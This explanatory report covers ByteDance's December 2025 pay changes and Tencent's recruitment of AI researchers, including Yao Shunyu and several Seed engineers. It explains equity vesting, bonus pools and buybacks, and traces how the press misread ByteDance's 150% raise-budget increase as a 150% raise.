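# ByteDance and Tencent's pay rises for AI talent, 2025–2026

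## Who are ByteDance and Tencent, and how do they pay their AI staff?

On 19 December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, emailed its staff around the world about their pay. Lv (2025) reports in *ByteDance Lifts 2025 Bonus Pool by 35%* that the company promised to spend 35% more on bonuses than the year before and 150% more on raises. Eight days earlier The Information, an American technology news site, had reported that ByteDance's rival Tencent was hiring away its AI researchers. According to later reports, Tencent was offering rivals' senior staff twice their current pay. Around the new year, reports combined the two stories and often described the 150% increase in spending on raises as a 150% raise. Tom's Hardware made this mistake in the title of *Chinese firms Bytedance and Tencent reportedly offer massive 150% pay increases*, though not in its text, and Aliyeva, in *Chinese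 giants pay big to attract AI specialists*, wrote of a salary increase "of up to 150%".

### What the two companies sell

Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance in Beijing in 2012, and Liang Rubo is now its chief executive. Its best-known products are the short-video apps TikTok, used abroad, and Douyin, used in China. Douyin had more than 900 million monthly users in October 2026, and ByteDance's AI chatbot, Doubao, had more than 300 million, according to 彭's *一批北大和清华博士，从字节和腾讯拿到数百万年薪* (2026). ByteDance also sells cloud computing to businesses through Volcano Engine. The company's 2025 revenue was about $200 billion, close to Meta's, according to The Information, as cited in 虎嗅's *字节凶猛* (2026).

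Tencent, a Shenzhen company, owns WeChat, a messaging app that more than a billion people use every month. Pony Ma, who co-founded Tencent, is its chairman and chief executive. Video games brought in more than 30% of its revenue at the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *Tencent chief says gaming business under threat, catching up in AI*. Its cloud business is small for a company of its size. An executive told a staff meeting that the group that runs it took in a little over 37 billion yuan ($5.3 billion) in 2025, according to Zheng (2026), *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration, Pulls Up ByteDance’s Doubao Phone*.

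Tencent's shares trade on the Hong Kong stock exchange. ByteDance has never listed, and in January 2026 The Information placed it beside SpaceX as perhaps the largest technology company still in private hands. This difference matters for pay. ByteDance faces less pressure from shareholders over profits, as Gordon (2026) pointed out in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, and its employees cannot sell their shares on an exchange. It also need not publish accounts, so outsiders learn its revenue, and most of what they know about its salaries, from leaks and press reports.

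### Seed and Hunyuan

ByteDance's AI models come from a division named Seed. The company opened an AI Lab in 2016, but the lab's researchers mostly worked on existing products, such as the recommendation systems that choose what a user sees next. According to *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, ByteDance's language group had about 100 people before 2023, but only about ten worked on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In 2023 ByteDance set up Seed to build models and a separate group, Flow, to build the apps that run on them, such as Doubao. Seed was first led by Zhu Wenjia, who joined ByteDance in 2015 and had once run its news app Toutiao.

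By December 2026 Seed had about 1,000 people, under 1% of ByteDance's workforce if the total was still near its 2024 level of 110,000. They work on language, images, video, speech, robots and scientific problems such as protein structure. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reported that Seed has been separate from the rest of the company since its founding, with a head who reports directly to top management and its own share scheme, the Doubao shares. Its internal structure changes often. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) listed four departments added in August 2026: one for the data on which models first train, one for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and two that adapt the trained models, for office work and for conversation.

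Wu Yonghui, the current head of Seed, came from Google. After finishing a doctorate in 2008, Wu spent nearly 17 years there, working on search ranking, then machine translation with neural networks, then large models. In 2023 Wu became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and worked on its Gemini models. Zhang Yiming, who no longer ran ByteDance day to day but had been meeting AI researchers in person since late 2023, took eight months to recruit Wu, according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*.

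Wu joined in February 2025 as head of foundational research, a post that TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, compared to chief scientist. Zhu remained in charge of turning models into products. Both reported to Liang, and several technical leaders moved from Zhu's team to Wu's. Wu then interviewed more than 100 of Seed's core researchers individually and found many able people whose groups cooperated poorly. Some teams had been meeting once every three months. Wu had them report monthly and pushed groups to share code and data. In October 2025, two months before the pay email, Zhu began reporting to Wu, which put Wu in charge of the whole division, according to 雷峰网.

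Tencent's counterpart to Seed is Hunyuan, the name of both its family of models and the teams that build them. Hunyuan models power Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot. When Tencent presented its results in March 2025, Ma described a "careful consideration" to use open-source models, which other developers publish for anyone to run, alongside its own (Fortune, 2025). Tencent's AI researchers, data and computing power were spread across the groups that run WeChat, games and cloud. At the end of 2025, the company combined them into three new departments, for AI infrastructure, AI data and data computing, and named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as chief AI scientist. Sun (2026), in *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield*, called the restructuring arguably Tencent's largest technical reorganisation since 2018.

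### A leader and a latecomer

The gap between the two was easiest to see in their chatbots. The research firm QuestMobile counted weekly users in China for 8–14 December 2025, the week in which the news of Tencent's poaching broke:

| Chatbot | Developer | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 155 million |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 81.56 million |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 20.84 million |

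ByteDance's Doubao had more than seven times Yuanbao's audience, although Tencent could advertise Yuanbao to everyone on WeChat. ByteDance also bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, three people with direct knowledge of the purchases told The Information.

ByteDance led in hiring as well, though the best counts date from the months after the email. *脉脉报告揭AI人才争夺战* (赵, 2026) reports that Maimai, a Chinese professional network, ranked ByteDance first for new AI job advertisements between January and July 2026, with Tencent fourth. ByteDance also ranked first for net inflow of AI staff, with Tencent third. The lead was probably not new, because the full headline of 每日经济新闻's *脉脉2026年春招报告* (2026), on Maimai's figures for January to April, describes ByteDance as "still" the big recruiter. Maimai's data cover only its own platform, but ByteDance's recruitment site supports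 the same conclusion. On 5 October 2026 it listed 11,187 openings for experienced staff, and a search for "AI" returned 4,791 of them. Few of those were for the researchers the companies compete to hire. 虎嗅 found only 257 in Seed, and about a quarter of the AI openings involved preparing data or grading models' answers.

All this makes ByteDance a leader in China, but Zhu Wenjia said in early December 2026, almost a year after the pay email, that the company still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by a fairly clear gap.

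Tencent's managers were open about being behind in AI. Ma told staff in January 2024 that the company was catching up. At the annual staff meeting on 26 January 2026, Ma conceded that it had moved too slowly and that its AI infrastructure was a weak spot, according to Sun. Zheng, covering the same meeting, reported a narrower admission that the integration of AI into WeChat "appears relatively slow", which Ma defended as a choice because Tencent wanted users to decide where AI appears in the app. The two accounts are compatible, since Tencent may have been deliberately cautious about WeChat even though it did not choose to have weak infrastructure.

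Tencent's slowness followed a strategy it had often used, which was to let others test a market and then overtake them with a better product and WeChat's enormous reach. Sun argued that this works badly for large models, because a company needs computing power, data and skilled people years before it has a product. Yao later disputed the idea that the race was lost, saying at a Tencent event in June 2026 that "AI is a long-term game" (Zheng and Liao, *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*).

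### What a pay package contains

When a Chinese newspaper writes that a researcher earns several million yuan a year, the figure usually combines a year's salary, bonus and equity. A doctoral graduate who joined ByteDance in 2026 told 智能涌现 that a package of 6 million yuan was "not all cash" but also included ByteDance options, Doubao shares and a bonus. Only the salary is fixed, because the bonus depends on somebody's judgement and the value of the equity depends on its price.

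ByteDance's managers give most employees one of eight ratings, which determines their bonus. The fifth-highest rating is "M", for meeting expectations. Two employees told the South China Morning Post in spring 2024 that an M usually brought a bonus of three months' salary, which would be 180,000 yuan for someone earning 60,000 yuan a month. That spring, ByteDance added a further 5% to 15% of the bonus for everyone rated M or higher, or 9,000 to 27,000 yuan in this example. It paid the extra amount in stock options unless there was a reason to pay cash. The details come from an internal email by Hua Wei, the head of human resources, described in the newspaper's article *ByteDance raises annual bonus for high-performing employees amid restructuring*.

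How much such a system pays depends on how managers grade their staff. In 2024 TikTok changed its reviews to stop managers from bunching most people around the middle, according to The Hans India's *ByteDance Plans 50% Bonus Hike in 2026*. A wider spread puts more people above an "M", for instance at "E" (exceeds expectations), and more below it. Researchers at Seed Edge, a unit ByteDance created in early 2025 for long-range research, are outside this system. They have no performance appraisals or periodic targets, because the company wanted to protect work that might take years to produce results.

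Equity is harder to value. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a set price, so it is worth the amount by which the share's price exceeds the set price, or nothing if the share is cheaper. If an employee has 1,000 options with a set price of $100 (an invented figure) and the share is worth $160, the gain is $60,000. If the share rises by a quarter, to $200, the gain rises by two-thirds, to $100,000. If it falls to $90, the options are worthless for the time being. Two people can therefore honestly give very different totals for the same job offer because they assume different share prices.

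Employees don't own the whole grant on the first day. It vests in instalments, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. In January 2024 ByteDance announced a faster schedule that would let staff turn options into shares and sell them every quarter instead of once a year, TechNode reported. Suppose a grant of 1,600 options vests evenly over four years. Someone who leaves after eleven months would keep 300 options under quarterly vesting but none under yearly vesting. The change made options more like ordinary pay, which helps with recruiting. It also weakened one reason to stay, because employees no longer had to wait for an anniversary.

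The same announcement changed the bonus. From 2025, the yearly reward would be a bonus of at most three months' salary plus performance options, with additional options for outstanding work. An M grade had usually brought a bonus of three months' salary already, so the cap left little room for larger bonuses at higher grades, and ByteDance had to reward its best people mostly with extra options.

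That made the price of ByteDance shares, and the chance to sell them, more important to the employees rivals most wanted. ByteDance is not listed on a stock exchange, so staff rely mainly on buybacks, in which the company offers to buy their shares at a price it sets. It paid $160 a share in November 2023. Between buybacks, employees have few ways to turn their shares into cash.

Tencent is publicly listed, so the market sets the value of its employees' shares. Before the Lunar New Year of 2021, the company gave some employees 100 shares each, which the South China Morning Post valued at HK$75,700 ($9,765) based on that Thursday's closing price. Because these were shares rather than options, they would keep some value even if the price fell. ByteDance could give its staff a public market for their shares by listing too. In January 2026, The Information suggested that the settlement of the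 long dispute over TikTok's American business might have cleared the way for a listing.

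## What did ByteDance promise, and what do 35% and 150% mean?

ByteDance announced its new pay terms only to its staff. Neither ByteDance nor TikTok had issued a public statement about them by 24 December 2025, according to Storyboard18, an Indian trade news site. Journalists in China, including Lv, reported on an email to employees worldwide, and Business Insider, an American business news site, reported on a memo to staff globally. These were almost certainly the same announcement, because both accounts describe 35% more money for bonuses and a new scale of ten job levels. But according to the Chinese reports, spending on raises goes up by 150%, or "1.5 times", while according to Business Insider, spending on rewards goes up by about 50%.

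### The bonus pool

ByteDance promised to spend 35% more on bonuses for 2025 than for 2024. English-language reports often call this a 2026 increase because staff receive each year's bonus after the year ends.

The bonus pool includes the stock options that ByteDance grants for good performance, so a 35% larger pool doesn't necessarily contain 35% more cash. The amount per person may not rise by 35% either. As a hypothetical example, if 10% more people shared the pool, the average bonus would rise by about 23%.

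According to The Hans India, Business Insider reported that ByteDance would invest 35% more in bonuses for employees rated "M" or above, and that those rated "E" could expect a still larger increase. Storyboard18, summarising the same report, says the 35% is for "strong performers". That makes the group sound more exclusive than it is, since M is the fifth-highest of eight ratings. When ByteDance paid a supplement to everyone rated M or higher in 2024, the South China Morning Post wrote that it would reach a significant portion of employees.

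Adding 35% to the usual M bonus of three months' salary gives about four months' salary, or 243,000 yuan for someone earning 60,000 yuan a month. This is only an illustration, because neither The Hans India nor Storyboard18 gives a number of months for any rating. ByteDance's January 2024 rules capped the cash part at three months' salary, so the company would have to pay the rest in options unless it had since lifted that cap.

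### The budget for raises

The 150% applies to the salary-adjustment budget, the money that ByteDance sets aside for pay increases in a year. Lv lists what the budget covers:

- increases in base salary for all employees;
- additional increases for people in key roles, high performers and staff who win promotion;
- the resulting rise in benefits, such as the company's contributions to social insurance and to the housing fund, a savings scheme for buying a home.

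ByteDance has not disclosed the size of this budget, so this example uses invented figures. A company with a wage bill of 1,000 million yuan set aside 40 million for raises last year, enough for an average raise of 4%. If it increases that budget by 150%, it adds 60 million and has 100 million to spend, enough for an average raise of 10%. Giving everyone a raise of 150% would take 1,500 million yuan, fifteen times the increased budget.

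| What "150%" or "1.5 times" might mean | Money for raises | Average raise |
|---|---|---|
| The budget grows by 150% | 100 million yuan | 10% |
| The budget grows to 1.5 times last year's | 60 million yuan | 6% |
| Everyone's salary grows by 150% | 1,500 million yuan | 150% |

The average raise of 10% depends on the 40 million set aside last year. If the company had set aside 20 million, the same 150% increase would pay for an average raise of 5%, and if it had set aside 80 million, 20%. The 150% shows how much more ByteDance meant to spend on raises than the year before, but it shows very little about how large those raises would be.

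Salaries would also rise by somewhat less than 10%, because the budget has to cover benefits. If each extra yuan of salary cost the company another 0.25 yuan in contributions, 100 million yuan would pay for 80 million in raises, or 8%.

Employees also wouldn't all get the average raise. Leaving the contributions aside, if managers gave 60 million of the 100 million to people who account for a fifth of the wage bill, those people would get an average raise of 30%, and everybody else would get an average of 5%. A researcher whom a rival is trying to hire, for instance, could get a 150% raise under such a scheme, but no account of the email mentions an individual raise of that size.

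### By 1.5 times, or to 1.5 times?

The third row of the table is clearly wrong. The second is harder to rule out, because some reports use the phrase "1.5 times". Wallstreetcn's *The salary increase wave for all giants* (2025) describes spending on salary adjustments as "rising 1.5 times compared to the previous cycle". Used loosely, that phrase could mean that the budget grew by 150% or by 50%.

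The Chinese wording is clearer. When Wallstreetcn's Chinese edition returned to the subject in July 2026, in *字节调整绩效规则 加大半年激励*, it wrote that the investment in raises "较上周期提升1.5倍" ("rose by 1.5 times compared with the previous cycle"). Read strictly, that is an increase of 150%, to two and a half times the old budget. A rise *to* 1.5 times the old budget would normally take 到 or 至 ("to") after the verb. People do confuse the two forms, in Chinese as in English, but the same sentence gives the increase in bonuses as 35%, so the writer would have had little reason to express a 50% increase as "1.5 times".

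Lv and the South China Morning Post both gave the figure as 150%. So did The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, according to the technology site tech360.tv. All of them may have been working from the same Chinese sentence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

As Storyboard18 describes it, Business Insider's 50% covers salary increases and bonuses together, compared with the previous review cycle. It therefore doesn't directly support the smaller reading, in which a budget grows to 1.5 times its size, or by 50%. But it can be used to check the two readings against each other.

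Suppose the company in the example paid 250 million yuan in bonuses last year, a quarter of its wage bill, in line with a usual bonus of three months' salary. Bonuses and raises together then cost it 290 million yuan.

- If bonuses grow by 35% and the budget for raises by 150%, the total comes to 437.5 million, an increase of 51%.
- If bonuses grow by 35% and the budget for raises by 50%, the total comes to 397.5 million, an increase of 37%.

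Only the larger reading gives Business Insider's figure of 50%. The amounts are invented, but the smaller reading fails with almost any amounts. If bonuses grow by 35% and the budget for raises grows by 50%, the total grows by a percentage in between, which is close to 50% only if bonuses are very small compared with raises. The larger reading gives exactly 50% if last year's budget for raises was 15% of the bonus pool, which is plausible for a company that pays large bonuses.

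Business Insider may have seen "1.5x" in an English version of the email, taken it to mean 50% more, and applied it to rewards as a whole. Its figure would then come from the same ambiguous phrase, so it couldn't be used to check what the phrase means. The Chinese wording would still point to 150%, which is the much more likely reading.

The example also shows that the smaller percentage increase may cost more, since the company spends an extra 87.5 million yuan on bonuses and an extra 60 million on raises. But the company pays the higher salaries again every following year, and bonuses calculated in months of salary rise with them.

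### Pay bands and job levels

ByteDance also raised the minimum and maximum total package at every job level. A higher minimum helps new recruits, and it helps existing staff who earn less than that if the company raises them to it. A higher maximum doesn't automatically raise anyone's pay, but it lets managers pay more without a promotion. If a level's range moved from 1–2 million yuan a year to 1.2–2.6 million, someone on 1.1 million might gain 100,000, while someone on 1.5 million would gain nothing automatically. A manager could offer an outside candidate 2.4 million, which previously would have required hiring them at a higher level.

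This may matter more for recruiting AI researchers than the budget for raises, which goes to existing employees. Neither Lv nor Wallstreetcn reports how much the limits changed.

ByteDance also replaced its five levels, which were divided into ten grades, with a single scale from L1 to L10. This looks mostly like a relabelling, since both systems have ten steps. The Hans India reports that the company also raised the performance it expected at each level, so someone whose work stayed the same could receive a lower rating than before, and therefore a smaller share of the larger pool.

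### More cash, and faster vesting

Business Insider reported that ByteDance would pay a larger part of bonuses in cash and a smaller part in stock options, while Lv wrote that the company would strengthen its stock option incentives. Both can be true if the bonus pool grows. For example, if a pool of 100 million yuan, half cash and half options, grows to 135 million and the cash portion rises to 60%, staff get 81 million in cash and 54 million in options, up from 50 million of each.

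By July 2026, however, ByteDance was shifting from cash to equity, at least in its mid-year award for people rated E or above. Wallstreetcn's Chinese edition reported that the company had previously paid this award entirely in cash, as a multiple of monthly salary. From the first half of 2026, ByteDance would calculate the award on salary plus the monthly value of an employee's equity. It would pay 25% in cash and 75% in performance options or restricted stock units, which become shares when they vest.

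Suppose an employee has a salary of 60,000 yuan a month, equity worth another 40,000 a month, and a one-month award. Under the old rule, the employee received 60,000 yuan in cash. Under the new rule, the award is worth 100,000 yuan, but only 25,000 of it is cash. The employee would receive more cash under the new rule only if the monthly equity were worth more than three times the salary. Whatever ByteDance did with annual bonuses, its best-rated staff had the preference for cash for about half a year.

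Business Insider reported that ByteDance cut the vesting period for employees' equity from four years to three. But an October 2026 letter to staff, described by the Chinese news site ifeng in *字节跳动开启新一轮期权回购* (2026), gives vesting periods of about five years for options in a hiring package and about three to four years for options earned through performance. The cut therefore seems to have applied to performance options, with older grants still vesting over four years, and not to the equity in a job offer.

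The same letter sets out how much of their vested equity employees may offer to sell back to the company, which is their main way of turning it into cash. For performance options granted before 1 January 2026, they may offer all of each instalment as soon as it vests. For those granted on or after that date, they may offer 55% when the instalment vests, plus another 15% for each full year that follows.

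For example, a grant of 1,200 performance options would come in four yearly instalments of 300 under the old terms and three of 400 under the new terms. This example simplifies the schedule to yearly instalments and assumes that ByteDance holds a buyback every year.

| Years after the grant | Options the employee could have sold, old terms | Options the employee could have sold, new terms |
|---|---|---|
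| 1 | 300 | 220 |
| 2 | 600 | 500 |
| 3 | 900 | 840 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,020 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 1,140 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Under the new terms, employees own the whole grant a year sooner but have to wait two years longer to sell all of it, and until then they can always sell less than they could have under the old terms. The change was therefore no improvement for anyone who mainly wanted cash. The faster vesting still helps people who leave in the second or third year, because they forfeit less.

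### Who gains most

The terms in the email applied to ByteDance employees in general, though headlines about it, including Lv's, usually mention AI. Seed, the division that builds AI models, employs under 1% of the company's staff. AI researchers could expect to do well under the provision for key roles, but that provision is one item in the budget, and Lv does not report which roles ByteDance considered key.

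The accounts also differ on how widely ByteDance meant to spread the money. Lv's list includes base salary raises for all employees. Storyboard18 writes that the company earmarked the additional budget for standout performers, and The Hans India reports that only people above certain performance thresholds would benefit. These accounts are compatible if everyone is eligible for an ordinary raise and most of the additional budget goes to people with high ratings. That was probably the plan, given that The Hans India also reports larger bonus increases for employees rated E than for those rated M.

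ByteDance also encouraged managers to give low ratings when they saw reason to, even if this caused friction, according to The Hans India. From July 2026, managers could also raise or lower an employee's overall rating based on how well the employee followed ByteDance's values and its leadership principles, which Liang Rubo had updated that June.

### The reasons ByteDance gave, and those others supplied

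According to Wallstreetcn's summary of the email, ByteDance wrote that its industry faced new opportunities and challenges. It wanted to reward and keep outstanding people and to attract the best from around the world, for whom "it's never too late to join". Business Insider quoted the company as wanting to "meet the moment". These reasons are vague, but ByteDance also committed itself to aiming for pay that was "leading among top-tier peers" in every market where it operates. According to Lv, it had never before used those words in an internal message about all its global markets. In the United States, such peers would include companies like Google and Meta, which pay far more than other Chinese firms do.

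The reports based on Business Insider's article give another reason for the shift to cash. TikTok had just told its American staff that part of its US business would move into a joint venture with investors including Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX. ByteDance would keep e-commerce, advertising and marketing, and the parties expected to close the deal in January 2026. Employees could not know how the deal would affect the value of their equity or their chances of selling it. One employee told Business Insider that more cash would appeal to people who prefer a reward they can count on.

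That explanation is sensible, but it seems to come from the journalists, not ByteDance. The Hans India writes only that the change "comes as" the company prepares the spin-off, and Storyboard18 writes that it "appears" intended to reassure people. The spin-off could also explain only part of the announcement, because the spin-off concerned one country and a worry about the value of equity is no reason to raise salaries in Beijing.

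Wallstreetcn linked ByteDance's pay rises to Chinese economic policy. The leadership's annual economic conference had ended on 11 December, eight days before the email, with a call for a plan to raise household incomes. Other large employers also announced raises or bonuses that month. The timing fits, but the article cites nothing from ByteDance that connects its pay rises to the policy.

### How a bigger budget became a 150% raise

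The earliest English reports got the figure right. Lv gave it on 19 December with the definition of the budget, and TMTPost's *ByteDance to Boost Employee Pay, Lifting 2025 Bonus Pool by 35%* (2025) repeated both three days later. On 26 December the English version of Wallstreetcn's article stated the figure twice. In one sentence, "salary adjustment investment" goes up 1.5 times. The other omits "investment", so the salary adjustments themselves go up. A reader who saw only that sentence could easily conclude that everyone's raise, or everyone's salary, would be two and a half times as large as the year before.

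On 30 December Tom's Hardware took the story from the South China Morning Post. It correctly reported in the text that ByteDance had allocated 150% more for future salary increases, but its headline referred to "massive 150% pay increases and 35% bonuses". The headline gets both figures wrong, because they describe growth in the budget for raises and in the bonus pool, not the size of individual raises or bonuses. OODA Loop, an American news digest, then reprinted the headline above the accurate text.

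Four days later, Aliyeva wrote in the Azerbaijani outlet Azernews that ByteDance was "planning a future salary increase of up to 150%". The article is probably a paraphrase of the one in Tom's Hardware, since it covers the same points in the same order: the two percentages, Tencent's offers of double pay, the hiring of Yao Shunyu and the 100,000 people who had lost technology jobs in the first half of 2025. But it adds the words "up to", which turn the growth of a budget into the largest raise an individual could get. Aliyeva also described a company-wide pay round as money for securing leading AI experts.

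The Hans India's headline, "50% Bonus Hike", similarly misstates Business Insider's figure. The article itself applies the 50% to the whole incentive pool and gives 35% for bonuses.

Despite the mistake, some outlets still reported the correct version. On 9 January 2026, The Star's *Massive year-end bonuses at Chinese internet, tech companies* (2026) referred to spending on salary adjustments, and tech360.tv referred to the budget for salary rises. The Tom's Hardware headline had also attributed ByteDance's percentages to Tencent, which the article does not support. The article says only that Tencent was reportedly hiring senior staff from competitors and offering some of them double their salary to move.

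## How has Tencent recruited from its rivals?

The story that Tencent offered double pay traces back to a single article, *Tencent Poaches ByteDance Researchers as China AI Race Heats Up*, which Juro Osawa, Qianer Liu and Jing Yang published in The Information on 11 December 2025. They wrote that Tencent had seemed for a couple of years to sit out the race to build the best models, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance competed, but that it might finally be ready to compete seriously.

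### The offers of double pay

According to a summary carried by news aggregators, The Information's unnamed sources said Tencent had aggressively hired AI researchers from ByteDance in recent months, in part by offering to double their salaries. Seeking Alpha's *Tencent said to have poached ByteDance's researchers to beef up AI talent*, a digest for investors, adds that Tencent had hired at least some of them. It does not give the number of offers or hires, or mention a reply from Tencent.

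Two statements by Tencent executives confirm a hiring drive, but neither mentions ByteDance or pay. Martin Lau, the company's president, said on an earnings call late in 2025 that it was "hiring more top-notch AI researchers" for Hunyuan, according to The Key Executives, a business site. Pony Ma told staff in January 2026 that Hunyuan had greatly changed its recruitment and organisation over the past year and had attracted more "native AI talent", according to *Another Young Scientist Joins Tencent as Principal Scientist of Hunyuan* (Sun, 2026).

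Later reports made a stronger claim. Yahoo Finance's *China's tech giants offer lavish year-end bonuses amid AI talent war* states that Tencent had lured several researchers from rivals by offering to double their salaries. The earlier summaries refer only to ByteDance, not to rivals in general. They support the claims that Tencent offered some people double pay and that it hired some people, but not that the people it hired accepted double pay. Those people may have moved for less, or negotiated more.

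There is some indirect support for very large offers. *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (任, 2026) quotes a headhunter with nearly ten years' experience who goes by the name Allen. He recalled that late in 2025 one large company, in a hurry to strengthen its model team, approached the core staff of leading model developers and generally offered them triple their pay. Allen did not name the company. The date and motive fit Tencent, but other large companies also wanted better model teams that winter.

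"Double their salaries" is also ambiguous. A recruiter quoted in 雷峰网's *AI人才3次大迁徙* (2026) said that shares make up more than half the pay of core technical staff at China's big technology companies. Suppose a ByteDance researcher has a total package of 3 million yuan a year: 1 million in salary, 250,000 in bonus (three months' salary) and 1.75 million in equity. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on what Tencent doubled:

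- If Tencent doubles the salary, and the bonus with it, but grants no equity, the new package is 2.5 million yuan, which is a pay cut.
- If it doubles the salary and bonus and matches the equity, the package is 4.25 million yuan, a rise of 42%.
- If it doubles everything, the package is 6 million yuan.

An offer had to include substantial equity to persuade a senior researcher to change employers, whatever the salary. Tencent had an advantage in making such offers because its shares are publicly traded.

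### Yao Shunyu

Tencent's best-known recruit, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI. Yao, who is from Hefei, studied at Tsinghua University in the Yao Class, an elite computer science programme named after Andrew Yao. After a doctorate at Princeton, Yao joined OpenAI in June 2024, according to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). A different researcher named Yao Shunyu worked at Anthropic. Caixin calls Tencent's recruit "Vinces Yao", which helps to tell the two apart.

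Yao works on agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as searching the web or editing files. In ReAct, a method Yao and colleagues proposed in 2022, a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. It writes down what it needs to find out, runs a search, reads the result and decides what to do next. Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, lets a model explore several lines of reasoning and abandon the weak ones. Yao also helped create SWE-bench, a widely used test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. At OpenAI, Yao contributed to Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and Deep Research, which gathers sources and writes reports.

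In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Yao had left OpenAI for Tencent. According to the Daily Star's account of the report, *Tencent hires top OpenAI researcher* (2025), OpenAI confirmed the departure without saying where Yao had gone, and sources put the pay package at up to 100 million yuan. Neither Yao nor Tencent answered Bloomberg's questions. But Tencent posted on WeChat a screenshot of a headline about the appointment, stamped "rumour", without specifying which details were wrong.

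The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI* describes the same denial more narrowly, saying that Tencent dismissed the pay figure. It gives that figure as *more than* 100 million yuan, about $14 million, and attributes it to speculation in the Chinese media.

The Decoder's version fits better with what happened next. If Tencent meant to deny the hiring itself, it contradicted itself three months later by announcing Yao's appointment. The Information's article, published six days before the announcement, also counts Yao among Tencent's recruits, according to Seeking Alpha's digest. So the hiring was real, and the stamp probably referred to the money, or perhaps to the job title. If Tencent was denying the 100 million yuan, the true amount could still be far lower, or the same money spread over several years. The figure remains a rumour that Tencent disputed, and no other figure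 has been confirmed.

Tencent made the appointment official on 17 December 2025, about eighteen months after Yao finished his doctorate. According to Caixin, Yao reports to Lau, the company's president, as chief AI scientist in the chief executive's office. He also heads the departments for AI infrastructure and large language models, and in that role he reports to Lu Shan, the president of the group that houses Tencent's central engineering teams. He therefore runs both the team that designs the language models and the team that builds the systems used to train them, and can take a disagreement between them straight to Lau.

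Yao first appeared in public in the new post on 10 January 2026, by video link at a conference in Beijing, and said "It feels great to be back in China", according to Yu (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*. Caixin's account suggests a professional reason for the move as well. Yao thinks China's main opportunity in AI is consumer products, and WeChat already combines the messages, payments and shopping that an agent would need to use. He has argued that Tencent should make its models good at using a person's context, such as their chat history, before it pursues benchmark scores. A new chief scientist would speak well of his employer's prospects, so this is weak evidence of why Yao accepted.

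When rumours spread in May 2026 that Yao was about to quit, Tencent called them "completely unfounded" (Yicai Global, 2026), a much clearer response than it had given about the pay. A month later Dowson Tong, a senior executive vice-president, said in an interview that Yao had done a lot to simplify things at the company (Zheng, 2026).

### Engineers from Seed

News of the other recruits came from the press or from the recruits themselves. In March 2026 the Chinese technology site 36Kr named four people who had moved from Seed to Tencent: Xiao Xuefeng, Zhang Chi, Huang Qi and Yuan Yufeng. TechNode summarised the report in English and listed the recruits' fields without their names. The table's pairing of Huang and Yuan with the two remaining fields is an inference.

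| Recruit | Previous work | Work at Tencent | How the move became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang Tianyu | Senior research scientist, Sea AI Lab, Singapore | Reinforcement learning for multimodal models | Pang's social media account, January 2026 |
| Xiao Xuefeng | Head of Seed's visual AI platform team | Joined Hunyuan | 36Kr, March 2026 |
| Zhang Chi | Infrastructure specialist at Seed | Joined Hunyuan | 36Kr, March 2026 |
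| Huang Qi | Seed, probably in training infrastructure | Not specified | 36Kr, March 2026 |
| Yuan Yufeng | Seed, probably in reinforcement learning | Not specified | 36Kr, March 2026 |
| Tian Yonglong | Researcher at OpenAI, earlier at DeepMind | Models that combine images and text | A source at Tencent, July 2026 |
| Feng Jiashi | Head of a vision research team at Seed | Head of the multimodal team in an AGI research centre | 任's article, November 2026 |

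Multimodal models handle images, sound or video as well as text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a person at most mental work.

At least two of the four engineers whom 36Kr named work on infrastructure, which makes sense given what Tencent lacked. A company trains a large model on thousands of chips. Each chip holds part of the model or works on part of the data, and the chips must exchange results after every step. If one is slow or breaks down, the rest wait. Infrastructure engineers decide how to divide the work, how to keep chips busy while data travels between them, and how to resume after a failure without losing days of progress.

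Suppose that a training run takes 60 days on a cluster that achieves 30% of its theoretical speed. Better software that raises this to 40% would cut the run to 45 days. With the old software, Tencent would have to buy a third more chips to finish as quickly, even if the extra chips worked as efficiently as the others. Headhunters told 雷峰网 that employers compete fiercely for these specialists because their work determines whether a cluster runs at full capacity.

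One of those headhunters said Tencent had enough computing power, so the weak infrastructure that Ma had conceded probably meant that the company couldn't use its chips well. 任 writes that the people from Seed filled gaps in this kind of work, including low-level training engineering and systems for visual models. 任 also cites a report that nearly 30 people who left Seed over the past year went to one large Chinese company to work on infrastructure and data. The report did not name the company, but the typical examples 任 gives are moves to Tencent.

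Reinforcement learning takes place after a model has learned from a large body of text. Developers set the model tasks, let it make many attempts at each, score the attempts and adjust the model so that the better ones become more likely. They rely on this method to improve reasoning, programming and the kind of agents that Yao works on. It puts a heavy load on training systems, because the model has to produce a huge number of attempts before it can learn from them, and a few very long attempts can delay all the others. A specialist in reinforcement learning would therefore get more done at a company that had also hired people to fix its training systems.

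The success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 showed Chinese companies how much they could gain from the later stage of training, which follows the initial training on text. 雷峰网 reports that they began to compete for people who knew how to do it. One headhunter estimated that recruitment for the initial stage had fallen 30% to 40% below its peak. The same article reports that the team behind one of Tencent's chat products hired many people from ByteDance's Seed to work on the later stage.

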